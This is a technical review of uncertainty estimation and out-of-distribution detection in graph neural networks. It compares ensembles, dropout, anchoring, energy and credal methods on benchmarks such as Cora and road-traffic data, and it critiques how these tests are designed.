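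Across the seven datasets in those experiments, TIDE improved the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate by up to 34% over strong baselines. It is less clear whether TIDE would help with extreme inputs. Separating out shortcuts does not stop a ReLU network's scores from growing linearly, so its energy would still need something like GEBM's penalty.

Its training also includes an information bottleneck, which rewards the network for discarding information that doesn't help predict the label. Wang and colleagues argue that this widens the gap between ordinary and OOD nodes. But a bottleneck could also remove the words that mark a new field, such as "actor critic" in Hart and colleagues' example.

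## Ensembles and other sampled networks

Energy and density scores come from a single trained network. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. Every member fits the training labels, but the members may make different predictions where there are no labels. Researchers hope that this disagreement grows away from the training data and so measures epistemic uncertainty.

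Suppose the labels are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The functions $x$ and $x^2$ both fit them. At $x = 0.5$ they differ by only 0.25, but at $x = 3$ one predicts 3 and the other 9, so a user who had both would trust neither. An ensemble gives this warning only if training finds both functions. If every run ended at $x$, the members would agree completely at $x = 3$, even if the true function were $x^2$.

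Repeated training takes a lot of computation, so some methods get several networks from one training run. Dropout switches off random units during training, and leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different network for each prediction. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each weight and draws a new set of weights for each prediction.

For classes, the mutual information in the entropy split measures disagreement. For a numerical target such as traffic speed, each of the $M$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the pooled prediction splits in a similar way:

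$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

An ensemble can make up for overconfident members, but only if their predictions differ. For example, two networks might each predict a speed with a standard deviation of 5 miles per hour. If their means are 50 and 70, the pooled variance is 25 + 100, which gives a standard deviation of 11.2. If their means are 59 and 61, the pooled variance is 25 + 1, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1.

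### The road-traffic benchmark

The ensemble members' predictions differed too little on the road network that Vieira and colleagues studied. Because the roads had no informative features, the graph networks received the known speeds at the training nodes as inputs. The table gives averages over ten runs, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
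| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble's likelihood score was 0.12 better than the single network's, which is less than the standard deviation of the single network's score between runs (0.39). The constant guess gave the true speeds about 2.8 times the probability density that the ensemble did, on average (geometric mean).

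A more accurate model can score worse because the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian prediction is, apart from a constant,

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For an error of 15 miles per hour, predicting a standard deviation of 5 instead of 15 raises the score by 2.9. The ensemble's members predicted variances that were too small, and their predictions differed too little from one another to compensate.

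The uncertainty of the Gaussian process, which used a Matérn kernel, increased with distance from the sensors, while the ensemble's did not. The task suited the Gaussian process because speeds change smoothly along roads and, without features, a neural network loses its usual advantage.

The likelihood scores alone are weaker evidence that this rising pattern was useful. If each method kept its predicted speeds but used one standard deviation for the whole map, equal to its typical error, the scores would be about 1.18 for the ensemble, 1.17 for the Bayesian GCN and 0.98 for the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's score could therefore come from accurate speeds and uncertainty of the right overall size, even if that uncertainty did not vary across the map. Using a single standard deviation in this way is not a practical method, because choosing it requires the true test speeds.

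Vieira and colleagues conclude from the Bayesian GCN's result that the failure is specific to ensembles. The Bayesian GCN did avoid the ensemble's extreme overconfidence, but it beat the constant guess by only 0.05, less than the standard deviation of 0.09 between its runs. It also had 50 hidden units per layer where the ensemble members had 100, so the models differed in size as well as in how their weights were sampled.

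### Near-agreement on other graphs

The failure on the road network was unusually severe. On the other node datasets in the benchmark, ensembles easily beat a constant guess but were hardly better than a single network. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, where the first three graphs are classification tasks and the last two are regression tasks.

| Graph | Constant guess | One network | Ensemble of five |
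|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.946 | 0.612 | 0.600 |
| CiteSeer | 1.792 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Tolokers2 | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.367 |
| Artnetviews | 1.425 | 0.993 | 0.958 |
| Chameleon | 1.415 | 0.868 | 0.749 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the difference between two scores gives the ratio of the likelihoods. By this measure, the ensembles gave the correct class about 1% more probability than a single network on Cora, and the gain was smaller on CiteSeer and Tolokers2. The gain was typically about 5% in regression and reached roughly 14% on Chameleon, although the Chameleon estimate was very uncertain. Gains on image benchmarks in earlier work were around 20%. Ensembles of ten networks gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

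Even these gains came mostly from better predictions, not better uncertainty estimates. When Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction on Artnetviews but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member, the likelihood barely changed. On Chameleon, the ensemble's likelihood improved while its calibration error rose from 13.7% to 26.6%.

The classification experiments compared the ensemble's score with the average score of its members, where lower is better. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can never score worse than this average, and the gap grows as the members disagree more about the probability of the true class. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average score is 1.20 and the ensemble's is 0.69. If they give it 0.82 and 0.78, the gap is only 0.0003. The measured gaps were close to zero.

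Epistemic uncertainty was correspondingly small. In classification, it rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. In regression, the epistemic variance was well below the aleatoric variance, whereas an earlier image study found it about five times as large. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse.

When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of all members into one network, it usually did worse than a single member. The members therefore had different weights, even though they computed nearly the same function. In several cases the best single network did nearly as well as the whole ensemble, so using validation data to choose the best of several training runs may give most of the benefit with only one network to run afterwards.

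### Does disagreement rise when the nodes change?

If the networks disagreed more on unfamiliar nodes, their low disagreement on ordinary ones would be harmless. Vieira and colleagues tested this on Tolokers2 and Artnetviews by training on the nodes with the lowest clustering coefficients and testing on those with the highest. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other.

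On Artnetviews, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%. On Tolokers2, average precision, which measures how well the model ranks members of one class above the rest, fell from 62% to 47%. But the ensemble improved on the likelihood of a single network by less than 3% on Artnetviews and less than 1% on Tolokers2.

This covariate shift is a hard test for a message-passing network, and it does not measure distance from the training nodes. The split adapts one from *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023), in which Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues trained on nodes with high clustering coefficients and tested on nodes with low ones. The entropy of a single network's predictions separated the two groups with an average AUROC of only 52%. They explain that standard graph networks cannot count triangles,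 which determine the clustering coefficient. If the members of an ensemble cannot detect a change, they are unlikely to disagree about it.

### A limit on disagreement from smoothness

Vieira and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of the collapse. Message passing tends to give linked nodes similar predictions. If all members also fit the same training labels, they have little room to differ nearby. The argument measures smoothness by Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences across all edges:

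$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} (z_i - z_j)^2$$

When every member fits the training labels exactly, the total epistemic variance over all nodes satisfies

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

The energy budget $\rho$ is an upper limit on the average energy of the members' predictions. $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels, so $\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the energy left for disagreement. The last term, $\lambda_U$, is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian with the training nodes' rows and columns deleted. It is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

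A member's deviation is its predictions minus the average over all possible training runs. The average energy of the deviations equals the average energy of the predictions minus the energy of the average prediction. The average prediction also fits the labels, so its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, and the average energy of the deviations is at most $\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}$. Each deviation is zero at every training node, so the sum of its squared values is at most its energy divided by $\lambda_U$, which gives the bound.

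Real networks do not fit labels exactly. If the mean squared error at each training node is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the bound becomes

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \inf_{\alpha > 0} \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min} + \alpha |\mathcal{L}| \varepsilon^2}{\lambda_\alpha}$$

where $|\mathcal{L}|$ is the number of training nodes and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ now allows errors of up to $\varepsilon$. The constant $\alpha$ sets a penalty on deviations at training nodes, and $\lambda_\alpha$ is the smallest value of $\mathcal{E}(x) + \alpha \sum_{s \in \mathcal{L}} x_s^2$ over all patterns $x$ whose squares sum to one. The bound holds for every positive $\alpha$, so one can use whichever gives the tightest limit.

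### Three nodes between labels, and three on a dangling chain

Two small graphs show the effect of connections. In one, three unlabelled nodes lie in a row between two labelled ones. In the other, a chain of three unlabelled nodes hangs from a single labelled node. Deleting the labelled nodes from each Laplacian leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

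The only difference is the last entry, because the node at the end of the chain has one link instead of two. With exact labels and one unit of spare energy in each graph, the limits are:

| | Between two labels | Dangling chain |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_U$ | 0.586 | 0.198 |
| Limit on total variance | 1.71 | 5.05 |
| Variances that reach the limit | 0.43, 0.85, 0.43 | 0.54, 1.76, 2.74 |

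The dangling chain allows about three times as much disagreement, with more than half of it at the far end. A user would want high uncertainty there, but the bound doesn't require the members to disagree. Suppose the chain's label is 0. If one member predicts 0.74, 1.33 and 1.66 along the chain and another predicts the negatives of these values, their average energy is 1 and their disagreement reaches the limit. If both predict 0 everywhere, they stay within the same energy budget but don't disagree.

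Smoothness does not rule out useful uncertainty either. With a very long length scale, the Gaussian process from the earlier five-node path gives variances that rise at every hop along this chain, from 1 to 2 to 3. Its random draws are still smooth enough to satisfy the bound, with an average energy of 3 against a limit of 15.1.

### What the bound leaves unexplained

The size of the energy budget depends on the trained network. For a GCN with ReLU layers and no added constants, an earlier theorem shows that the energy of the node representations shrinks geometrically with depth if the weights are small enough. If each layer at least halves the energy, three layers leave at most an eighth of it. But training could produce larger weights, so the theorem does not guarantee a small $\rho$.

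Vieira and colleagues illustrate the effect on an artificial path of 100 nodes. Between the labelled nodes, the predictions of ordinary networks that ignored the edges differed freely from one another. The GCNs' deviations varied smoothly along the path, and the members of a deeper GCN ensemble made nearly identical predictions.

The bound does not describe which of the permitted functions training tends to produce, so it cannot explain why the Bayesian GCN did so much better than the ensemble on the road network. Vieira and colleagues suggest that sampling weights around one solution spreads predictions more widely than retraining does, but the bound does not establish this. It also concerns only disagreement, so it cannot explain why each network's own predicted variance was too small.

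The bound applies only if every connected part of the graph contains a training node. In a part without one, all the predictions could rise or fall together by any amount without changing the energy. Paper C, the invented paper without links, forms such a part by itself. Message passing does not limit how much the members disagree about it, but they may still agree if its text is ordinary.

### Why dropout samples may agree

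Zhao and colleagues noticed in 2020 that disagreement between dropout samples was a weak signal on graphs. They tested how well a dropout GCN could detect nodes from classes left out of training. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, had an AUROC of 70.5% on Cora and 58.7% on Amazon Photo. The total entropy of the same predictions did better, at 80.9% and 84.3%, even though mutual information is the epistemic part of that entropy, which should identify unfamiliar nodes.

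Their explanation is that unlabelled nodes take part in training. The features of a paper from a withheld field pass through the network along with those of the other papers, so the network may learn to give stable outputs for it. Different dropout samples would then agree even though the network has no label for that field.

In an experiment on images, a model trained with ordinary supervision on 50 labelled handwritten digits had an average epistemic uncertainty of 0.140 on other digits and 0.249 on pictures of clothing. The training set was then expanded with 49,950 unlabelled images, half of them clothing. With virtual adversarial training, a semi-supervised method, uncertainty became higher on digits (0.116) than on clothing (0.049). Two other semi-supervised methods also reversed the order.

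The experiment shows that unlabelled OOD examples can suppress disagreement, but the analogy with a GCN is loose. Virtual adversarial training explicitly rewards stable predictions on unlabelled images, whereas an ordinary GCN's training objective covers only labelled nodes, and unlabelled nodes affect it only through message passing. The explanation also cannot apply to nodes that join the graph after training.

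### Imitating an ensemble with random anchors

Another way to get varied predictions from one network is to change how it represents its inputs. Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted stochastic centring, a method for images, to graphs. Their version, G-ΔUQ, replaces a node's features $x$ with the pair

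$$[\,x - c,\; c\,]$$

where $c$ is a random anchor. The pair contains the same information whatever the anchor, since adding its two halves recovers $x$. Training teaches the network to predict the correct label for training nodes under many anchors. For an unfamiliar node there has been no such training, so a change of anchor may change the prediction.

For node classification, Trivedi and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the node features and draw a separate anchor from it for each node during training. At prediction time, they run the network with ten anchors in turn, using the same anchor for every node in each run. The adjusted prediction is $\mu(1 - \sigma)$, where $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between anchors, so more variation between anchors lowers confidence.

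They tested the method on a version of Cora in which the training and test papers differ in their number of links. One test changed the range of link counts (a covariate shift), and the other changed the relationship between link counts and classes (a concept shift). The table gives calibration errors on the shifted papers, with and without a standard spline correction fitted to ordinary validation papers.

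| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 34.8% | 30.7% |
| G-ΔUQ | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary GCN with spline correction | 15.8% | 8.0% |
| G-ΔUQ with spline correction | 9.8% | 6.8% |

G-ΔUQ more than halved the calibration error. It also raised accuracy, from 47.0% to 51.8% under the covariate shift. But correcting the ordinary GCN after training did about as well under the covariate shift and better under the concept shift. Combining G-ΔUQ with this correction worked best, but not every correction combined well with it. With Dirichlet calibration, the covariate-shift error was 16.3% for the ordinary GCN and 35.6% for G-ΔUQ.

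Lower calibration error doesn't show that predictions varied most across anchors for the least familiar nodes. Trivedi and colleagues report OOD detection tests only for whole graphs, and the results were mixed. With a pretrained network, the largest gain in AUROC was from 34.5% to 44.6%, still worse than chance, and the largest loss was from 46.6% to 27.2%.

In the same study, plain ensembles also improved calibration on whole graphs. The networks classified handwritten digits converted into graphs, and the test digits were rotated by 40 degrees. An ensemble reduced the calibration error from 24.5% to 18.5%, and an ensemble of G-ΔUQ networks reduced it to 11.4%. The smoothness bound would not apply here, because it covers predictions for nodes.

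### Where ensembles found the distant nodes

The strongest contrary result for single nodes comes from a different test in the study by Bazhenov and colleagues that supplied the clustering split. They chose the node with the highest PageRank and ranked all others by their personalised PageRank from it. The top half counted as ordinary nodes and included all the training nodes. The lowest-ranked 40% of the graph counted as OOD. This comes close to a direct test of distance from the training region. The table gives AUROC in percent.

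| Graph | One GCN's entropy | Ensemble disagreement | Graph posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 87.1 | 93.3 | 73.1 |
| CiteSeer | 89.9 | 98.2 | 69.5 |
| PubMed | 66.3 | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| Amazon Computers | 86.5 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Amazon Photo | 93.3 | 96.7 | 90.9 |
| Coauthor CS | 85.7 | 87.5 | 64.8 |
| Coauthor Physics | 87.7 | 91.9 | 74.1 |

Ensemble disagreement was the best score on six of the seven graphs. This is compatible with epistemic collapse, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If mutual information were 0.001 bits on every ordinary node and 0.003 bits on every distant one, AUROC would be 100%, but the disagreement would still be far too small to correct an overconfident prediction. Ensembles can therefore help find distant nodes even when their probabilities are hardly better than a single network's.

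The accuracy results suggest that the ensemble's members sometimes disagreed substantially as well. On CiteSeer's distant nodes, a single network averaged 57.0% accuracy and the ensemble 64.7%. Averaging identical predictions cannot change accuracy, so the members must have chosen different classes for many of these nodes. On ordinary nodes, the gain was less than one point. Vieira and colleagues measured near-agreement on CiteSeer for ordinary test nodes, and their shifted test did not use distance. Collapse may therefore be weaker far from the training region than their results suggest.

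Distance alone may not explain these results. Choosing training nodes from one region also changed how common each class was in the training set, so some distant nodes probably belonged to classes with few training examples. The table also compares the ensemble's disagreement with a single network's entropy, not with the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so it does not separate the benefit of measuring disagreement from the benefit of averaging.

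Disagreement did less well when Bazhenov and colleagues treated the nodes with the lowest PageRank as OOD. Its AUROC was 56.2% on CiteSeer, against 68.0% for a single network's entropy, and 70.6% on CoraML, against 75.7%. Low-PageRank nodes are scattered across the graph and can be close to training nodes, so a score meant to measure missing knowledge won't necessarily flag them.

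## Tests with nodes unlike the training nodes

The results for ensembles suggest that a method's performance can depend on how researchers choose or create the unfamiliar nodes. Few of the common tests directly measure distance from the training nodes.

### Feature noise from mild to extreme

In 2024, Fuchsgruber and colleagues ran feature-perturbation tests with three strengths of noise. The mildest draws each word independently at its usual frequency, so an altered CoraML paper has about 50 words, like a real one, but in unrealistic combinations. For example, two words that each appear in 2% of real papers, always together, would appear together in only 0.04% of altered papers, and almost 4% would contain just one of them.

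Gaussian noise, the strongest of these perturbations, can give a paper a value of 1.3 for one word and −0.7 for another. Real text produces only 0s and 1s, so a one-line check for other values would find every altered node. A high AUROC on this test shows that a score still works on extreme inputs, where many scores fail, but it is weak evidence that the score works on realistic ones.

Binary noise includes each word with a probability of 50%, so how extreme it is depends on how many words the nodes normally have:

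| Graph | Words in a real node | Words in a noisy node | AUROC of GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor CS | 60 | 3,400 | 99.5% |
| CoraML | 50 | 1,440 | 94.5% |
| Amazon Photo | 259 | 372 | 64.2% |

GEBM, the corrected energy score, did worst where the noise changed the number of words least. The graphs also differ in other ways, but the same way of adding noise clearly produces tests of very different difficulty.

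The number of altered nodes also affects the results. Fuchsgruber and colleagues altered half the graph. A node with five neighbours then has a 97% chance that at least one of them is noisy, so the unaltered nodes used for comparison usually have corrupted data nearby. The test penalises scores that rise near corrupted data, even though the second axiom of Stadler and colleagues requires them to. Meneghini and colleagues altered one node at a time in a separate copy of the graph, which isolates that node's response. But they used only 100 altered nodes per test, so sampling error alone can move an AUROC near 50% by about three points.

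### Left-out classes

A leave-out-class test uses real nodes, and a warning about a node from the left-out class is always justified because the network has no output for that class. But a left-out class usually brings both new words and a new region of the graph, so a good result doesn't show which of the two the score detected.

The difficulty also depends on which classes are withheld. PubMed has only three classes, so its results come from withholding one and training on the other two. Fuchsgruber and colleagues tried withholding either the last classes in each dataset's list or those with the most heterophilic links.

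Removing classes makes the remaining problem easier, which can lower uncertainty on ordinary nodes and so raise AUROC. On CoraML, the GCN classified 90.3% of ordinary papers correctly with four classes to choose from, and 75.8% in the noise tests, which kept all seven. Part of that gap may be because the noise tests removed a random half of the papers from training.

### Leakage from nodes left in the graph

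Many tests hide the labels of the OOD nodes but keep the nodes in the training graph. Suppose a training paper has three neighbours, one of which comes from a left-out field and contains the phrase "actor critic". If the GCN averages the paper and its neighbours equally, the phrase enters the paper's representation with a value of 0.25, and training adjusts the phrase's learned weights. With two layers, every OOD node within two edges of a training node can affect the learned weights in this way. If the researchers remove the OOD nodes and their edges before training, and the phrase appears nowhere else, its weights receive no such adjustment.

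Leakage can help Hart and colleagues' distance penalties, which use the edges between OOD nodes, but Zhao and colleagues suspected that it weakened the signal from their dropout samples. Leaving the OOD nodes in the training graph is a mistake only if such nodes would arrive after training in the real application.

A cruder kind of contamination occurs when the OOD set includes familiar examples. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a study of a benchmark outside the graph literature, found a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

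### Splits by position and structure

Bazhenov and colleagues left all features and edges unchanged and split the nodes by a structural property. In their tests, they left out the 10% of nodes between the ordinary half and the OOD nodes. The omitted nodes are the closest to the boundary, so leaving them out makes detection easier.

The splits are based on how people collect labels. A search company might label its most popular pages first (the popularity split), or a crawler might explore outwards from one page (the locality split). The density split uses the clustering coefficient. The table gives averages over eight graphs, with the entropy of a single network's predictions as the uncertainty score.

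| Split | OOD nodes | Drop in accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Low PageRank | 4.4 points | 81.4% |
| Locality | Far from the most central node | 13.6 points | 85.7% |
| Density | Few links between neighbours | 5.5 points | 52.1% |

AUROC can be high even when there is little need for a warning. On Coauthor CS, the locality split had an AUROC of 85.7%, although accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The density split on OGB-Products, a large network of products, had an AUROC of 36.0%, but there was little need for a warning there because accuracy fell by just 0.1 points.

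Still, graphs with larger drops in accuracy tended to have higher AUROCs, with rank correlations across the eight graphs of 0.62 for popularity, 0.52 for locality and 0.74 for density. Eight graphs are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it suggests that entropy partly reflects the errors and not just the split.

A network that classifies OOD nodes more accurately can be worse at detecting them. Bazhenov and colleagues changed their network to process each node more independently of its neighbours. On the popularity split, accuracy on the OOD nodes improved on five of seven graphs and fell on none, but the AUROC for detecting those nodes fell on all seven.

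In the low-homophily test of Fuchsgruber and colleagues, mixed neighbourhoods also make a node's class ambiguous. On CoraML, detection using the entropy of the GCN's predictions already reached 71.3%, compared with 76.7% using GEBM. Much of the detectable signal may therefore be aleatoric.

### A benchmark for networks of texts

Random numbers do not imitate an unusual document well. *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TextTopoOOD, a benchmark built from 11 networks whose nodes, such as papers, products and social media users, have texts. The benchmark replaces words with synonyms or antonyms, adds typing errors, rewires edges, swaps texts between nodes and separates papers by year. For left-out classes, a language model chooses topics that are close to the known ones or far from them.

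Most of these changes have an adjustable strength, which allows a more informative test than a single AUROC. A user can increase the change in steps and check whether uncertainty rises with it. But a larger setting does not always move a node farther from the data. One of the changes mixes a node's features $x_i$ with those of two random nodes:

$$\tilde{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\left(w\,x_j + (1-w)\,x_k\right)$$

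where $w$ is random between 0 and 1. If the three nodes are unrelated, the altered node's average squared distance from the centre of the data is $(1-\alpha)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha^2$ times that of an ordinary node. This falls to 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and rises only to 0.67 at $\alpha = 1$. The "OOD" nodes are therefore closer to the centre than ordinary ones, and a score based on distance from the centre would tend to rank them as the more familiar.

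Swapping the texts of two nodes tests only how a node's text relates to its neighbours, because every text in the graph is still an ordinary one. A score that ignores edges cannot detect the swap. If the two nodes belong to the same class, both the new text and the old links still point to the correct label, so whether the network should be uncertain depends on whether the user wants to find wrong labels or hijacked accounts.

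### A perfect AUROC without a steady rise

Even a well-designed test can hide how uncertainty changes with distance, because AUROC only compares one group with another. In this invented example, each row represents the same number of nodes:

| Hops from training nodes | Group | Error rate | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 10% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 15% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
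| 3 | Ordinary | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | OOD | 40% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5 | OOD | 55% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 6 | OOD | 70% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 100%, since every OOD node scores higher than every ordinary one. But score A falls with each hop inside both groups and rises only at the boundary the researchers drew between them. A user who rejected the most uncertain third of the predictions under score A would keep the nodes six hops away and have an error rate of 29% on the predictions that remained. Under score B, the error rate would be 21%.

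### Direct checks of distance

Four simple experiments show more than a single AUROC can, and none of them requires retraining.

One test is to **multiply one node's features** by 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and plot the uncertainty, which should not fall as the input becomes extreme. Fuchsgruber and colleagues plotted energy against feature magnitude and found that the plain energy score fell, while GEBM's score stayed close to it near the training data and rose farther out. If the software divides each node's features by their sum, scaling has no effect unless it is done after that step. Scaling also covers only one line through feature space. Moving gradually from one node's features to those of a very different node tests less extreme inputs.

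One test removes a node's edges and compares its uncertainty with and without them, which shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the neighbours. If a paper with garbled features in a citation graph looks uncertain alone but not in the graph, message passing is hiding the signal. The comparison is harder to interpret for a GCN, because the network was trained on averages of each node's features and its neighbours' features. If a node and its three neighbours have independent noise of the same size in their features, averaging halves the noise's standard deviation. Removing the edges doubles it again, and the network may respond to that change alone.

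One test keeps a node's own features and corrupts those of one neighbour, then two, and so on. Suppose a model averages evidence over a node and its four neighbours, each with 10 units, and corruption reduces a neighbour's evidence to zero. With seven classes, the node's vacuity rises from 0.41 to 0.47, 0.54, 0.64 and 0.78 as the number of corrupted neighbours goes from zero to four. A GCN may instead become more confident if the new features are extreme. Giving the neighbours ordinary features from another class tests the third axiom, under which aleatoric uncertainty should increase. These expectations assume homophily.

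One useful check is to plot uncertainty and error together by hop distance. For class probabilities, this means comparing average confidence with accuracy at each distance, which shows whether the network is overconfident or underconfident there. Hsu and colleagues measured calibration error by hop distance, but those errors could not show which. The most distant groups are often small. With 25 nodes and an error rate of 40%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so repeating the experiment with several training sets helps. A second plot by feature distance is also useful because graph distance and feature distance usually increase together.

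### One model, three tests and two kinds of uncertainty

In their October 2026 comparison on PubMed, Meneghini and colleagues scored every model with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The table gives AUROC in percent, with aleatoric first and epistemic second. The kernel network is Zhao and colleagues' evidential network, which trains on evidence computed from hop distance.

| Model | Left-out class | Binary noise | Gaussian noise |
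|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 73.0 / 76.9 | 59.3 / 63.8 | 56.0 / 64.2 |
| GPN with penalty on evidence | 77.1 / 85.7 | 57.9 / 61.5 | 56.9 / 62.1 |
| LOP-GPN | 78.1 / 65.1 | 44.6 / 68.9 | 58.8 / 76.7 |
| CUQ-GNN with APPNP | 69.3 / 64.3 | 65.2 / 61.6 | 94.2 / 99.4 |
| CUQ-GNN with GCN | 71.7 / 59.1 | 61.3 / 55.4 | 85.8 / 94.5 |
| Kernel network | 62.7 / 50.0 | 67.9 / 28.8 | 0.1 / 100.0 |
| Ensemble of ten GCNs | 72.8 / 73.3 | 69.6 / 60.4 | 8.3 / 37.5 |

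In the full comparison, epistemic uncertainty was the best score for all nine evidential models on Gaussian noise, but for only four on binary noise and three on the left-out class. Reporting whichever score did best on each test therefore overstates what a user could achieve.

The kernel network is the extreme case. On Gaussian noise, its epistemic score separated noisy nodes from ordinary ones perfectly, but its aleatoric score ranked almost every noisy node as more certain than the ordinary ones. The dropout samples probably each gave one class a probability near 1, as ReLU networks tend to do on extreme inputs, but the class differed between samples. Total uncertainty, which many users would look at first, had an AUROC of 34.2%. On binary noise, the network's epistemic score was also below chance on CoraML and CiteSeer, at about 42% on both.

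Poor uncertainty scores do less harm when a model still classifies the altered nodes correctly. With Gaussian noise, GPN classified 82% of the altered papers correctly, close to its 83.7% on ordinary ones, so its weak separation of the two did little harm to anyone relying on its labels. The GCN ensemble classified only 40% of them correctly, yet both of its scores ranked them as more certain than ordinary papers. With binary noise, the kernel network also ranked the altered papers as more certain, but it classified 77% of them correctly, so the reversed ranking was less dangerous than it would seem from the AUROC alone.

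### Credal networks

A credal network gives each class a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, published in December 2025, the last layer predicts a midpoint and a half-width for each class score. A modified softmax turns the lowest and highest scores, $a^L$ and $a^U$, into probability limits:

$$q_i^L = \frac{e^{a_i^L}}{e^{a_i^L} + \sum_{k \ne i} e^{a_k^U}}, \qquad q_i^U = \frac{e^{a_i^U}}{e^{a_i^U} + \sum_{k \ne i} e^{a_k^L}}$$

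The lower limit on a class's probability combines that class's lowest score with the other classes' highest scores, and the upper limit does the opposite. The credal set contains every set of class probabilities within these limits. The highest entropy in the credal set is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

With two classes and midpoints of 1 and 0, the results are:

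| Half-width of both scores | Probability of class 1 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% to 88% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 5% to 99% | 0.06 bits | 0.94 bits |

Under this measure, complete ignorance (a range from 0 to 100%) has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, whereas the mutual information for a belief spread evenly over that range is only 0.28 bits. But the measure also depends on where the range lies. A range of 40% to 60% has 0.03 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while an equally wide range of 79% to 99% has 0.66 bits.

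The main version of the network, CredalLJ, feeds the representations from all layers into this final step. In leave-out-class tests, it was compared with an ordinary ensemble on four heterophilic graphs and two homophilic ones. These are AUROCs in percent, again with the aleatoric score first:

| Graph | CredalLJ | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 72.4 / 77.7 | 74.0 / 30.2 |
| Squirrel | 73.9 / 77.0 | 58.3 / 59.1 |
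| ArXiv | 65.8 / 63.8 | 58.2 / 65.5 |
| Patents | 70.8 / 60.1 | 48.2 / 60.4 |
| Coauthor | 86.6 / 70.9 | 95.3 / 94.8 |
| Reddit2 | 66.4 / 67.3 | 58.8 / 72.1 |

CredalLJ has the best result on all four heterophilic graphs only if one picks the better of its two scores for each graph. Its epistemic score alone clearly beats the ensemble on Chameleon and Squirrel but not on ArXiv or Patents. On Coauthor, which is homophilic, its better score is almost nine points behind. A nearest-neighbour score on the same joined layers, similar to JLDE, reached about 70% on Chameleon and Squirrel but was below 50% on the other four graphs.

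### Is detecting OOD nodes the right test?

All these tests assume that a model should have higher epistemic uncertainty on nodes that the researchers labelled OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that this label depends only on the task and the training data, not on the model being monitored. A node can therefore count as a missed detection even when the model's prediction for it is correct.

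Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known class fits best, not whether an input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar kind of image because it shows two objects. They also trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether distance in its internal representation could identify dogs. The AUROC was only 53.7%, where 50% is chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

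Density estimates have a related weakness. Suppose ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking points by how improbable they are under the true distribution of ordinary data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them simply by size gives 92.1%, the best possible, although it corresponds to a badly wrong model of the ordinary data. The best score for OOD detection is the ratio

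$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

so it depends on what the OOD data look like, which a model trained only on ordinary nodes cannot know.

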